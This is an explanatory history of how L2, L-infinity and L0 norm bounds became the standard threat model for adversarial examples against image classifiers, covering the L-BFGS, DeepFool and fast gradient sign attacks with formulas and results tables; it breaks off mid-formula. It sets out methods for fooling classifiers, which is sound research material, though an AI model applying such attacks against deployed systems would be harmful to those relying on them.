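# How L-infinity, L2 and L0 bounds became the default adversarial threat model

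## Adversarial examples, norms and threat models

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), when they found that alterations a person could hardly see made deep image-recognition networks misclassify images they had previously classified correctly.

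Someone who wants a wrong answer from an image classifier could crop the picture, rotate it, cover half of it, or make a new one from scratch, but most of the research leaves these attacks aside. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) surveyed papers that propose defences and inferred one set of rules common to well over fifty of them. Under these rules, the attacker receives an image from the same source as the test data and may change it in any way that keeps the Lp norm of the change, a measure of its size, at or below a limit ε. Nearly all of this research uses one of three measures: L2 (the Euclidean length of the change), L-infinity (the largest change to any pixel) or L0 (the number of pixels changed). *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still names these three as the common constraints.

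### Images, classifiers and gradients

A classifier receives a greyscale image of h by w pixels as a vector x of n = hw numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so n = 3hw. Images in MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits used in much of the early work, are 28 by 28 pixels, so n = 784. A perturbation δ is another vector of n numbers, and the altered image is x + δ. Every entry of x + δ must also lie between 0 and 1 to be a valid pixel value.

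The classifier turns x into one score per class, converts the scores into probabilities, and outputs the class with the highest probability. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an image x whose true label is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

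Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and adjusts θ to make the loss smaller. An attacker can hold θ fixed and compute the gradient with respect to x instead. This gradient, written ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. For a small perturbation,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ∇ₓL · δ.

Backpropagation, the procedure that yields the training gradient, yields this one too, so the attacker pays roughly the price of a single training step.

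The approximation also shows why the attacker's problem needs a limit on the size of δ. The term ∇ₓL · δ has no maximum of its own, because doubling δ doubles the term. Without a size limit, only the bounds of 0 and 1 on each pixel would constrain it, and an image pushed to those bounds may no longer resemble the original. With a size limit, the term has a maximum that depends on how size is measured, because the largest gain per unit of size is the gradient's dual norm (L1 for an L-infinity limit, L2 for an L2 limit).

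### Three measures of size

For p ≥ 1, the Lp norm of a perturbation is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p).

Setting p = 2 gives the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, which is ordinary distance extended to n dimensions. As p grows, the largest change increasingly dominates the sum, and in the limit the formula gives the L-infinity norm, or maximum norm, max |δᵢ|.

The formula does not define L0 directly, since 1/p has no value at p = 0. But if one drops the outer power and lets p shrink towards zero, every nonzero term tends to 1 and every zero term stays at 0, so the sum becomes a count of the coordinates that changed. Researchers customarily call this count a norm, although it does not meet the requirement that multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its norm by the size of that number. Doubling every change in δ leaves the count the same. In practice,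 a change of 1/255 adds as much to L0 as a change from black to white.

Counting changed pixels is slightly ambiguous in colour images, because each pixel has three coordinates. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, counted a pixel once if any of its three values differed. They also matched each measure with a published attack: L2 with the 2013 attack of Szegedy and colleagues, L-infinity with the fast gradient sign method of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, and L0 with the saliency-map attack of *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues.

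The set of all inputs within a distance ε of an original image is called a norm ball, and its radius ε is the attacker's budget. Its shape depends on how distance is measured. An image with two pixels can be plotted as a point in a plane. The L2 ball is then a disc around the original. The L-infinity ball is a square with sides of length 2ε parallel to the axes, because each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the other. With a budget of one pixel, the L0 ball is a cross formed by the horizontal and vertical lines through the original, extending to the edges of the permitted range. With a budget of two pixels, it contains every possible image.

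The L2 and L-infinity balls are not very different in two dimensions, where they are a disc and a square, but they are very different for an image with 784 pixels. With n pixels, a corner of the L-infinity ball lies at a Euclidean distance of ε√n from the centre, so for 784 pixels the corners are √784 = 28 times as far out as the centres of the faces. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can reach a corner by changing every pixel by ε.

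The measured size of a perturbation depends heavily on the norm. If an attacker changes m pixels by the same amount a, the perturbation has an L0 norm of m, an L-infinity norm of a and an L2 norm of a√m. For example, an attacker could change every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1, or flip eight pixels from fully black to fully white or the reverse.

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
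| All 784 pixels change by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 8 pixels change by 1 | 8 | 2.83 | 1 |

The L2 sizes of the faint change to the whole image and the eight flipped pixels are within about one per cent of each other. Under L-infinity, the flipped pixels are the larger change by a factor of ten, while under L0 the faint change is larger by a factor of 98. Of the two, an L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows only the faint change, a budget of ten changed pixels allows only the flipped pixels, and an L2 budget of 3 allows both. A defence that is perfect under either the L-infinity or the ten-pixel budget may still fail against the change that budget excludes.

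L0, L2 and L-infinity don't depend on where the changes fall, so shuffling the entries of δ among the pixels leaves all three the same. Yet eight white pixels scattered over a digit look like dust, while eight in a row look like a pen stroke.

Papers use different units, so their numbers can't always be compared directly. Szegedy and colleagues divided the sum of squares by n before taking the root, which turns the example's 2.8 and 2.83 into 0.1 and 0.101. Carlini and Wagner did not divide by n. Some authors also measure brightness from 0 to 255, so the same budget may appear as 8/255 in one paper and 8 in another.

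### What a norm bound leaves out

In computer security, a threat model is a description of the attacker a defence is meant to withstand. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that even researchers with no interest in security should specify one, because a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivial to refute.

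The attacker's goal determines what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one label chosen in advance. The untargeted task is never harder, since an attacker can try every wrong label and keep whichever needs the smallest change. Some applications call for narrower goals. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries about malicious files classified as harmless and may not care about harmless files classified as malicious.

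An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute ∇ₓL exactly, to black-box, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Another reason is that any model withstanding every white-box attacker also withstands attackers who know less, but the converse does not hold. By 2025 white-box access had become the most common evaluation scenario, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

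Capability covers what the attacker can do to the input, and a norm bound such as "L-infinity at most 0.1" describes only part of it. The bound doesn't specify whether the attacker wants a particular label or has seen the parameters. It also leaves out other aspects of capability. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether the attacker picks the starting image or has to accept one, and Carlini and colleagues point to the usual unstated assumption that the attacker can set pixel values directly rather than through a camera.

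Researchers speak of "the L-infinity threat model", although a threat model also covers the attacker's goal and knowledge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". Using the bound as shorthand does little harm among specialists who infer the goal and knowledge from convention. It did more harm while the conventions were still forming. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, complained that most publications on these attacks neglected the threat model altogether.

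Besides describing an attacker, the bound is meant to keep the true label unchanged. A misclassified x + δ counts as an error only if its true label is still y, and people cannot check every point in a norm ball. Carlini and colleagues state the working assumption that a small change under the chosen measure does not alter the true class. Whether this holds depends on ε. It fails at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, because the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey with every pixel at 0.5. A classifier must give that grey image one label, which will be wrong for every image from any other class, however the classifier was trained.

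A stated bound also determines what counts as breaking a defence. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claims to resist attacks with an L2 norm of at most 1.5. In their view, someone who defeats it with changes of less than 0.1 per pixel has done useful research but has not broken the defence, because it made no claim about L-infinity. Such an attack can exceed the L2 bound, since changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 2.8.

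### Smallest change or fixed budget

A norm can enter an attack in two ways. In a minimum-distortion attack, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y,

where f(x) is the label the classifier outputs. In a fixed-budget attack, someone chooses ε beforehand and the attacker looks for the most damaging perturbation inside the ball:

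maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Both attacks keep the pixels between 0 and 1, and the targeted version of the minimum-distortion attack requires f(x + δ) = t for a chosen label t. The minimum-distortion attack returns a distance for each image, and researchers usually report the average. The fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each image, and the share of images that the model still classifies correctly is its robust accuracy at ε.

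In principle, fixed-budget and minimum-distortion attacks provide the same information. An image survives a budget of ε exactly when its smallest adversarial perturbation is larger than ε, so the smallest perturbations for all images determine the robust accuracy at every budget, which can be drawn as a curve. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends drawing this curve using minimum-distortion attacks under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. In practice, neither problem can be solved exactly for a large network, so attacks only approximate the solution, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

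A single reported number omits most of the curve of accuracy against perturbation size, and the choice of number can change which classifier appears more robust. Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same four images. The smallest adversarial perturbations have sizes 1, 1, 4 and 4 for classifier A, and size 2 on every image for classifier B. A is more robust by average distance, at 2.5 against 2. At a fixed budget of 1.5, B still classifies all four images correctly and A only two. At a budget of 3, A classifies two correctly and B none. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) ran 15 attacks against 16 models and found that which of two defences performed better could depend on the budget. Minimum-distortion attacks do not require anyone to choose a budget, but in a fixed-budget evaluation that choice can determine the ranking.

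A minimum-distortion attacker stops just past the class boundary, where the model is barely wrong, while a fixed-budget attacker uses the whole budget to make the model as confidently wrong as possible. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) regard the second attacker as more realistic and call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that the smallest perturbation shows how sensitive a model is, but a security assessment should assume an attacker who uses everything available. This seems right when there is a real limit on what the attacker can do, but less obviously so when the limit is a number that a researcher chose.

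Biggio and colleagues considered such limits from the start. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), the online copy of a paper they first published in 2013, keeps the attacker within a maximum distance d_max of the original. It leaves the choice of distance to the application, because the distance should reflect the effort or cost of the manipulation. For a spammer, it might be the number of words that can change before the message stops making sense.

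Research on adversarial examples in deep networks began as a study of how the networks behave. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation δ, measured by its L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂. Two years later, Papernot and colleagues classified attackers against deep learning by their goals and capabilities. Capabilities meant mostly information, in five grades from full knowledge of the training data and network down to a collection of input-output pairs. The taxonomy did not classify attackers by the size of the perturbation, which was still minimised under whatever norm was "appropriate" to the inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, the attacker maximises the loss over a set S of allowed perturbations, which "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary". In their experiments, S was an L-infinity ball.

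## Euclidean distance and the first attacks of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues tested an assumption about how neural networks generalise. A trained network can recognise an object from a new angle, even though the new image is far from every training image when compared pixel by pixel. Researchers who tried to explain this took for granted an easier kind of generalisation, in which the network gives the same, correct label to every image within some small radius of each training image. The assumption can be stated in any norm, since a small enough ball in one norm fits inside a given ball in any other. It is also reasonable in computer vision, where changes too slight to see do not normally alter what a picture shows.

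Szegedy and colleagues searched for the nearest misclassified image because random sampling around a training image rarely finds one, and they hoped to use the results for training. Their argument did not involve an attacker. They compared the search to hard-negative mining, which retrains a model on examples it gets wrong. In one experiment, they kept a changing pool of adversarial examples in the training set of a small digit classifier. They judged the method by its error on unaltered test digits, which fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone and about 1.3% using dropout (switching off random units during training).

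### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to find the perturbation δ with the smallest L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, that gives an image x a chosen wrong label t and keeps every pixel valid. This targeted minimum-distortion attack is hard to compute because of the condition f(x + δ) = t. A label either changes or does not, so the condition has no gradient to follow. The set of images with label t can also have almost any shape in a deep network, so a local search may settle on a perturbation that is not the smallest. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, pointed out that the untargeted version is nonconvex even for a linear model, because the wrongly labeled images are all those outside a convex region. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that the problem is NP-hard for networks in general.

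Szegedy and colleagues therefore moved the condition into the objective:

minimise c|δ| + L(θ, x + δ, t) subject to the same pixel limits.

The loss L is now the loss for the target label, so it is small when the network confidently assigns the image to class t. The constant c sets how much a small perturbation counts relative to a confident wrong answer. For a fixed c, both terms have gradients, so an ordinary optimiser can minimise their sum.

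They used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from the last few gradients and so usually reaches a minimum in fewer steps than plain gradient descent. The box-constrained version keeps every variable between a lower and an upper limit. The method suits this problem because the unknowns are pixel values, which are relatively few. Tabacof and Valle had 784 for MNIST and 146,523 for a network that takes colour photographs as input, while the largest networks of the time had hundreds of millions of weights.

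One run of the optimiser is not enough, because nobody knows the right c beforehand. Tabacof and Valle spelled out the outer search, with a constant C that multiplies the loss instead of the perturbation:

1. Start with a tiny C and run the optimiser. The loss hardly counts, so the best perturbation is close to zero and the label stays the same.
2. Double C and run the optimiser again, until the network outputs t.
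3. Try the midpoint between the largest C known to fail and the smallest known to succeed. Replace one of the two with the midpoint, depending on the result.
4. Repeat until the gap is negligible, and return the perturbation from the last success.

Szegedy and colleagues described searching for the smallest c that produces the target label, which, read literally, is backwards. Their c multiplies the size of the perturbation, so a smaller c permits a larger change, and the search should be for the largest c that still produces the target label. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, restated it as a search for the maximum, but the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) still describes increasing c until an adversarial example appears.

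The size term is also ambiguous. Szegedy and colleagues used ‖δ‖₂ in the original problem, but the penalty version has single bars with no subscript, which could mean the L2 norm, its square or a per-pixel average. Carlini and Wagner used the squared norm in both versions when they restated the attack, and they kept the two-term form for their own L2 attack. Squaring does not affect which perturbation is smallest, but it changes the trade-off that a given value of c sets between the two terms.

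### The first measurements

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel. On AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition on ImageNet photographs, they reported an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 images. They showed several altered photographs that looked like the originals but were labelled "ostrich" by AlexNet. The table gives their results for six digit classifiers, with the L2 length (28 times the distortion) added. The last column gives each model's error under random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

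| MNIST model | Test error | Distortion | L2 length | Error under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 | 5.0% |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 | 10.1% |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 | 18.3% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 | 0% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 | 0% |
| Autoencoder features, 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 | 0.8% |

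The listed distortions reduced each model's accuracy to 0%. Random noise of similar or greater size had little effect on the networks with hidden layers. Accuracy was still 51% under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable.

The three linear models show that the weakness is not limited to deep networks, although Goodfellow and colleagues complained a year later that many readers thought it was. They also show a drawback of using average distance as a score, since the most resistant model, at 0.14, misclassifies one in five ordinary digits.

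Root mean square and L2 length can rank the same changes differently across datasets. AlexNet's root mean square of 0.0065 is about a ninth of the smallest MNIST figure. But AlexNet's input is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and if the average runs over all of them, the L2 length is about 2.5, compared with 1.6 for MNIST. The change to the photograph is harder to see because it is spread over 192 times as many numbers.

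All these averages are upper bounds, since the optimiser may miss the smallest perturbation. Later attempts gave different figures for similar networks. For example, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports 0.089 for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, compared with 0.065 in 2013. Differences in training and in the search may each explain some of the gap.

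Szegedy and colleagues also tested each model on the adversarial examples made for the others. Those made for the linear model with extreme weight decay fooled the other five between 34% and 76% of the time. Those made for the network with 100-unit layers fooled the others only 2% to 29% of the time. The first set had more than twice the distortion of the second, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a perturbation's direction from that of its size.

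"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also reports an experiment in which two networks of different shapes were trained on one half of the MNIST training images and a third network on the other half. Adversarial examples made for the first network, with a distortion of about 0.06, fooled the second network 26% of the time and the third 6%. When the same perturbations were scaled up to 0.1, they fooled the second network 98% of the time and the third 43%, while Gaussian noise of 0.1 caused errors less than 3% of the time. The perturbation directions therefore transferred to a network that shared no training images with the first, but the perturbations had to be larger to fool it often.

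The stretching formula divides x′ − x, the difference between the altered and original images, by ‖x′ − x‖₂ and multiplies the result by 0.1. If the double bars meant Euclidean length, as they do elsewhere in the paper, the new perturbation would have an L2 length of 0.1 and a root mean square of 0.0036, about a seventeenth of the earlier 0.06. The reported rise from 0.06 to 0.1 makes sense only if the norm in the formula is the root mean square.

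### Why Euclidean length

Szegedy and colleagues gave no reason for choosing L2 and did not compare it with other norms. Their evidence that the changes were imperceptible was the pictures they showed. Later writers sometimes supplied a perceptual reason. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, for instance, credits the L2 constraint with making the altered images perceptually similar to the originals, though a small enough bound in any norm would have done the same.

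Euclidean distance made the optimisation easier, because L-BFGS relies on gradients and neither the maximum norm nor L0 suits it well. The derivative of ‖δ‖₂² with respect to a pixel is twice the change to that pixel, so the gradient depends on the change to every pixel. The maximum norm has a nonzero derivative only at the pixel with the largest change, and it is not differentiable when several pixels tie for the largest. The derivative of L0 is zero wherever it exists, because slightly adjusting a pixel that has already changed doesn't alter the number of changed pixels.

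Euclidean length also suited the paper's theoretical analysis, which asks how much each layer of a network can magnify a perturbation. A layer has a Lipschitz constant Lₖ if two inputs at distance d always produce outputs at distance at most Lₖd. Since each layer feeds the next, the whole network magnifies distances by at most the product

L = L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

Most layers in AlexNet compute max(0, Wx + b) for a matrix of weights W. Adding b to two vectors doesn't change the distance between them, and replacing negative values with zero never increases it. The layer can therefore increase the distance between two inputs by at most the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, which for Euclidean length is W's largest singular value. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, does not increase distances either.

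For AlexNet the bounds were 2.75 for the first convolutional layer, between 7 and 11 for the other four, and between 3 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Their product, L, is about 790,000. Suppose the network's top score leads the runner-up by 10. A perturbation δ can change the gap between two scores by at most √2 · L‖δ‖₂, so the bound guarantees that the label won't change only for perturbations shorter than about 0.000009. The perturbations that fooled AlexNet were around 2.5 long. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training.

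This analysis also works in the maximum norm, with the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W in place of the largest singular value. But singular values were a familiar tool, and later work on L2 guarantees still uses them.

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried a penalty of this kind and used the 2013 distortion to measure success. Their stated aim was to make the smallest adversarial perturbation more noticeable, and they measured its average size in their experiments, though they also imagined an attacker who knows a network's parameters and makes it fail consistently. To save time, they used one value of c for each model, chosen so that at least 99% of the attacks succeeded.

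Their first defence was an autoencoder, a network trained here to turn altered digits back into the originals. It removed at least 90% of the errors. But an attacker can treat the autoencoder and the classifier as one larger network and attack that. The distortion needed to fool their convolutional model then fell from 0.095 to 0.038, so by the L2 measure the defence had made the model easier to fool. Training with a penalty on how strongly each layer responds to small changes in its input raised the distortion needed, from 0.095 to 0.106 for the same model and from 0.084 to 0.107 for a smaller one. The error on ordinary digits also rose, from 0.9% to 1.2% for the convolutional model and from 1.8% to 2.3% for the smaller one.

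### Distance to the boundary and random noise

The size of the smallest L2 perturbation is the straight-line distance from an image to the classifier's decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. Fawzi and colleagues defined a classifier's robustness as the average of this distance over the data. They worked with two classes and separated robustness from accuracy, since a classifier that gives every image the same label has no boundary to cross, however inaccurate it is.

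One of their examples shows that a classifier can be accurate without being robust to small perturbations. Each image contains a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other, and every pixel is slightly brighter in the first class, by an amount too small to see. A linear classifier can label all of these images correctly by adding up the brightness, but an equally invisible change in brightness reverses the label even though the line has not moved. A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line instead. For images of four pixels, the smallest perturbation that changes its label has an L2 length of 0.71, however faint the brightness difference is.

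They also explained the gap between adversarial perturbations and noise that Szegedy and colleagues had measured. For a linear classifier, only the part of a perturbation that points straight at the boundary brings an image closer to it. In n dimensions, a random perturbation of length η typically has a component of only about η/√n in that direction, so noise must be on the order of √n times as long as an adversarial perturbation to change the label. If the noise is allowed to change the label 1% of the time, their theorem puts the factor between 0.31√n and 1.07√n, which is between 9 and 30 for MNIST. When a linear classifier had to tell fours from fives, with images scaled to unit length, its average adversarial distance was 0.08 and it withstood noise of length 0.97, which is 12 times as long.

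*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries do not curve too sharply. It also covered attackers who can search only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. The shortest successful perturbation is then longer by a factor of about √(n/m). When m is 1% of n, the factor is 10, and the perturbation may still be too small to notice. The proofs rely on Euclidean geometry, in which all directions are equivalent, whereas the length of a step in the maximum norm depends on how it lines up with the pixel axes.

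Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as pockets of very low probability, which left open whether they were isolated points. Tabacof and Valle made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added random noise to each image 100 times and checked the labels. Moving an image completely out of the adversarial region took considerably stronger noise than the distortion that had moved it in. The regions were therefore fairly large, though less stable than those around the original images.

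### DeepFool

L-BFGS was slow. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) reported that it took more than 50 seconds per image on a 2015 laptop, using one network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. At that speed, one pass over the 50,000 training images would have taken about 29 days. They proposed a much faster way to estimate the smallest perturbation.

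Their method starts from a linear classifier with two classes, which outputs the sign of f(x) = w · x + b. Its boundary is a flat surface, a hyperplane, and the shortest way there runs at right angles to it. The smallest perturbation and its length are

δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂² and ‖δ‖₂ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

A linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b with w = (3, 4) and b = −2 gives the two-pixel image x = (0.4, 0.7) a score of f(x) = 2. Since ‖w‖₂ = 5, the decision boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 away in Euclidean distance, and the smallest perturbation that reaches it is δ = (−0.24, −0.32).

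A deep network is not linear, but its gradient gives a linear approximation near any point. DeepFool replaces the network with this approximation, steps to the approximate boundary, computes a new approximation there and repeats until the label changes. With several classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class k as

|fₖ(x) − f₀(x)| / ‖∇fₖ(x) − ∇f₀(x)‖₂,

where f₀ is the score of the original class, and steps towards the nearest. No one has to choose a target label or a constant c. The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. They usually needed fewer than three steps. The method has no guarantee of finding the smallest perturbation, and its stated problem, unlike the one of 2013, does not require pixels to stay in the valid range.

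They measured robustness by dividing the L2 length of the resulting perturbation by that of the image and averaging over the test set. The table compares their estimates with those from L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack designed for the maximum norm. Smaller values are closer to the true minimum. The times are for one image, on a graphics card for ImageNet and on the laptop for the other datasets.

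| Network and dataset | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (0.05 s) | 0.12 (over 2 s) | 0.39 (0.01 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (0.22 s) | 0.039 (over 7 s) | 0.13 (0.05 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (0.51 s) | not run | 0.035 (0.05 s) |
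| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.80 s) | not run | 0.047 (0.08 s) |

A perturbation about 370 times shorter than the image was enough to change the classification on one ImageNet network, and about 530 times shorter on the other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues rounded these figures to 1,000 in the paper and to 100 in their 2017 review, *The Robustness of Deep Networks*.

The comparison slightly favors DeepFool because the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, which produces a large L2 distance. The fast gradient sign method also used one step size for all images, large enough to make the classifier mislabel 90% of them, while DeepFool set the size of the change separately for each image.

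Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also adapted the method to any Lp norm with p of at least 1, including the maximum norm, by measuring the gradient in the dual norm and changing the direction of the step to match. In the two-pixel example, the maximum-norm distance is |f(x)| divided by the L1 norm of w, or 2/7, and the smallest perturbation lowers both pixels by that amount, about 0.29. The L2 solution changes the second pixel more than the first because the classifier is more sensitive to it. This may be why the L2 perturbations in the 2013 figures follow the outline of the object, while maximum-norm ones look like random noise. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes this contrast.

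In the maximum norm, DeepFool still found smaller perturbations than the other attack, but the gap was narrower. For LeNet on MNIST, the perturbations measured 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for the other attack, a factor of 2.6 compared with 5 in L2. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, the factor fell from 4.3 in L2 to 1.9. Much of DeepFool's advantage in the main table therefore came from measuring a maximum-norm attack by its L2 length. DeepFool's extension to other norms does not cover L0.

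DeepFool was also fast enough to use in training. Five extra passes over training images altered by DeepFool raised the measured robustness of the MNIST networks by 50% and of the Network in Network model by about 40%. Training with the fast gradient sign method's larger perturbations sometimes lowered robustness, and it raised the Network in Network model's test error from 11.5% to 21.2%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the larger perturbations were changing what the images showed. When they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 or 3, robustness also fell, and some images of the digit 1 began to look like 7s.

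### How small is small enough

None of these measures requires a budget, but calling a classifier fragile requires some idea of which distances are small. Fawzi and colleagues noted in 2015 that Szegedy's group had never derived a threshold and seemed to regard a root mean square of up to about 0.1 as small enough not to change the true label. Fawzi's group computed the average distance from a training image to the nearest image of the other class, and treated distances up to a tenth of that average as safe. For the fours and fives the average was 0.72, which put the limit at 0.072. The linear classifier's 0.08 was slightly above that limit, but they still called the classifier highly non-robust.

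Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, doubted that Lp norms could measure how visible a perturbation is. They argued that the smallest perturbation in an Lp norm may be quite visible on some images, while a slight shift or rotation produces a large distance but leaves a picture that anyone would accept as the same. They proposed a score that first aligns the two images and then compares their brightness, contrast and structure, but they still reported the L2 and L-infinity sizes alongside it.

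A threshold in one norm also does not translate into another. An L2 ball that reaches the corners of an L-infinity ball has a far larger volume. Fawzi and colleagues argued that comparing the two is unfair to L2, because the larger ball must contain more images whose true class has changed. They proposed comparing balls of equal volume, which pairs an L-infinity budget of 0.1 on MNIST with an L2 radius of about 1.4.

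Even on those terms, they thought L-infinity was probably the better choice for MNIST, where nearly every pixel is black or white and a small change to each cannot turn one digit into another. But they also constructed a case where L-infinity fails. In pale drawings of a basketball and a football, no pixel differs by as much as 0.11, so an L-infinity budget of 0.11 allows one drawing to be changed into the other, while an L2 ball of equal volume does not. They concluded that the right norm depends on the application.

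## The maximum norm and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues measured perturbations by their L2 length without giving a reason. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues chose the maximum norm and justified it as part of a theory of why adversarial examples exist. They argued that deep networks are easy to fool because they are nearly linear, whereas earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting.

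### From sensor precision to a norm

Their argument has four premises:

1. Digital sensors and file formats have limited precision. An image that stores each pixel in 8 bits loses every difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white.
2. A classifier therefore has no good reason to respond to a perturbation whose every entry is smaller than this precision. If the classes are well separated, x and x + δ should receive the same label whenever ‖δ‖∞ < ε, where ε is small enough for the sensor or file format to discard.
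3. Such a perturbation can still change a linear score w · x by a large amount. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the change can reach εmn.
4. Deep networks behave almost linearly, so a perturbation that works on a linear model should work on them too.

The maximum norm follows from the point about precision, because a sensor rounds each pixel separately. An L2 bound would not capture this, because a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.1 could change a single pixel by 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, which a sensor would easily record.

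Deep networks are nearly linear partly by design. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, z), which is linear on either side of zero, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Engineers favour such units because they make training easier. According to lecture notes from MIT, a network of ReLUs is piecewise linear: its inputs fall into regions, and the network computes a single linear function within each one. Researchers later disagreed mainly about how large those regions are and how much the function changes between them.

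### The sign step and dual norms

A perturbation δ changes a linear score by w · δ = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Under an L-infinity budget, each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. A term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, and it then equals ε|wᵢ|. The best perturbation and its effect are therefore

δ = ε sign(w) and w · δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

The sum of the absolute weights is n times their average m, which gives the εmn of the argument. For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced w with the gradient of the loss:

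δ = ε sign(∇ₓL).

They called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient, while L-BFGS needs many for each value of c. It is a fixed-budget attack that changes every pixel by exactly ε, except where the gradient is zero or the change would push the pixel past black or white. The perturbation therefore ends at a corner of the L-infinity ball. No other perturbation in the ball increases the loss of a two-class linear classifier more, but against a deep network, the attack's effectiveness depends on how accurate the linear approximation of the loss is.

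The same reasoning works for other norms. For L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that ∇ₓL · δ is at most ‖∇ₓL‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points along the gradient. The best step is

δ = ε∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂,

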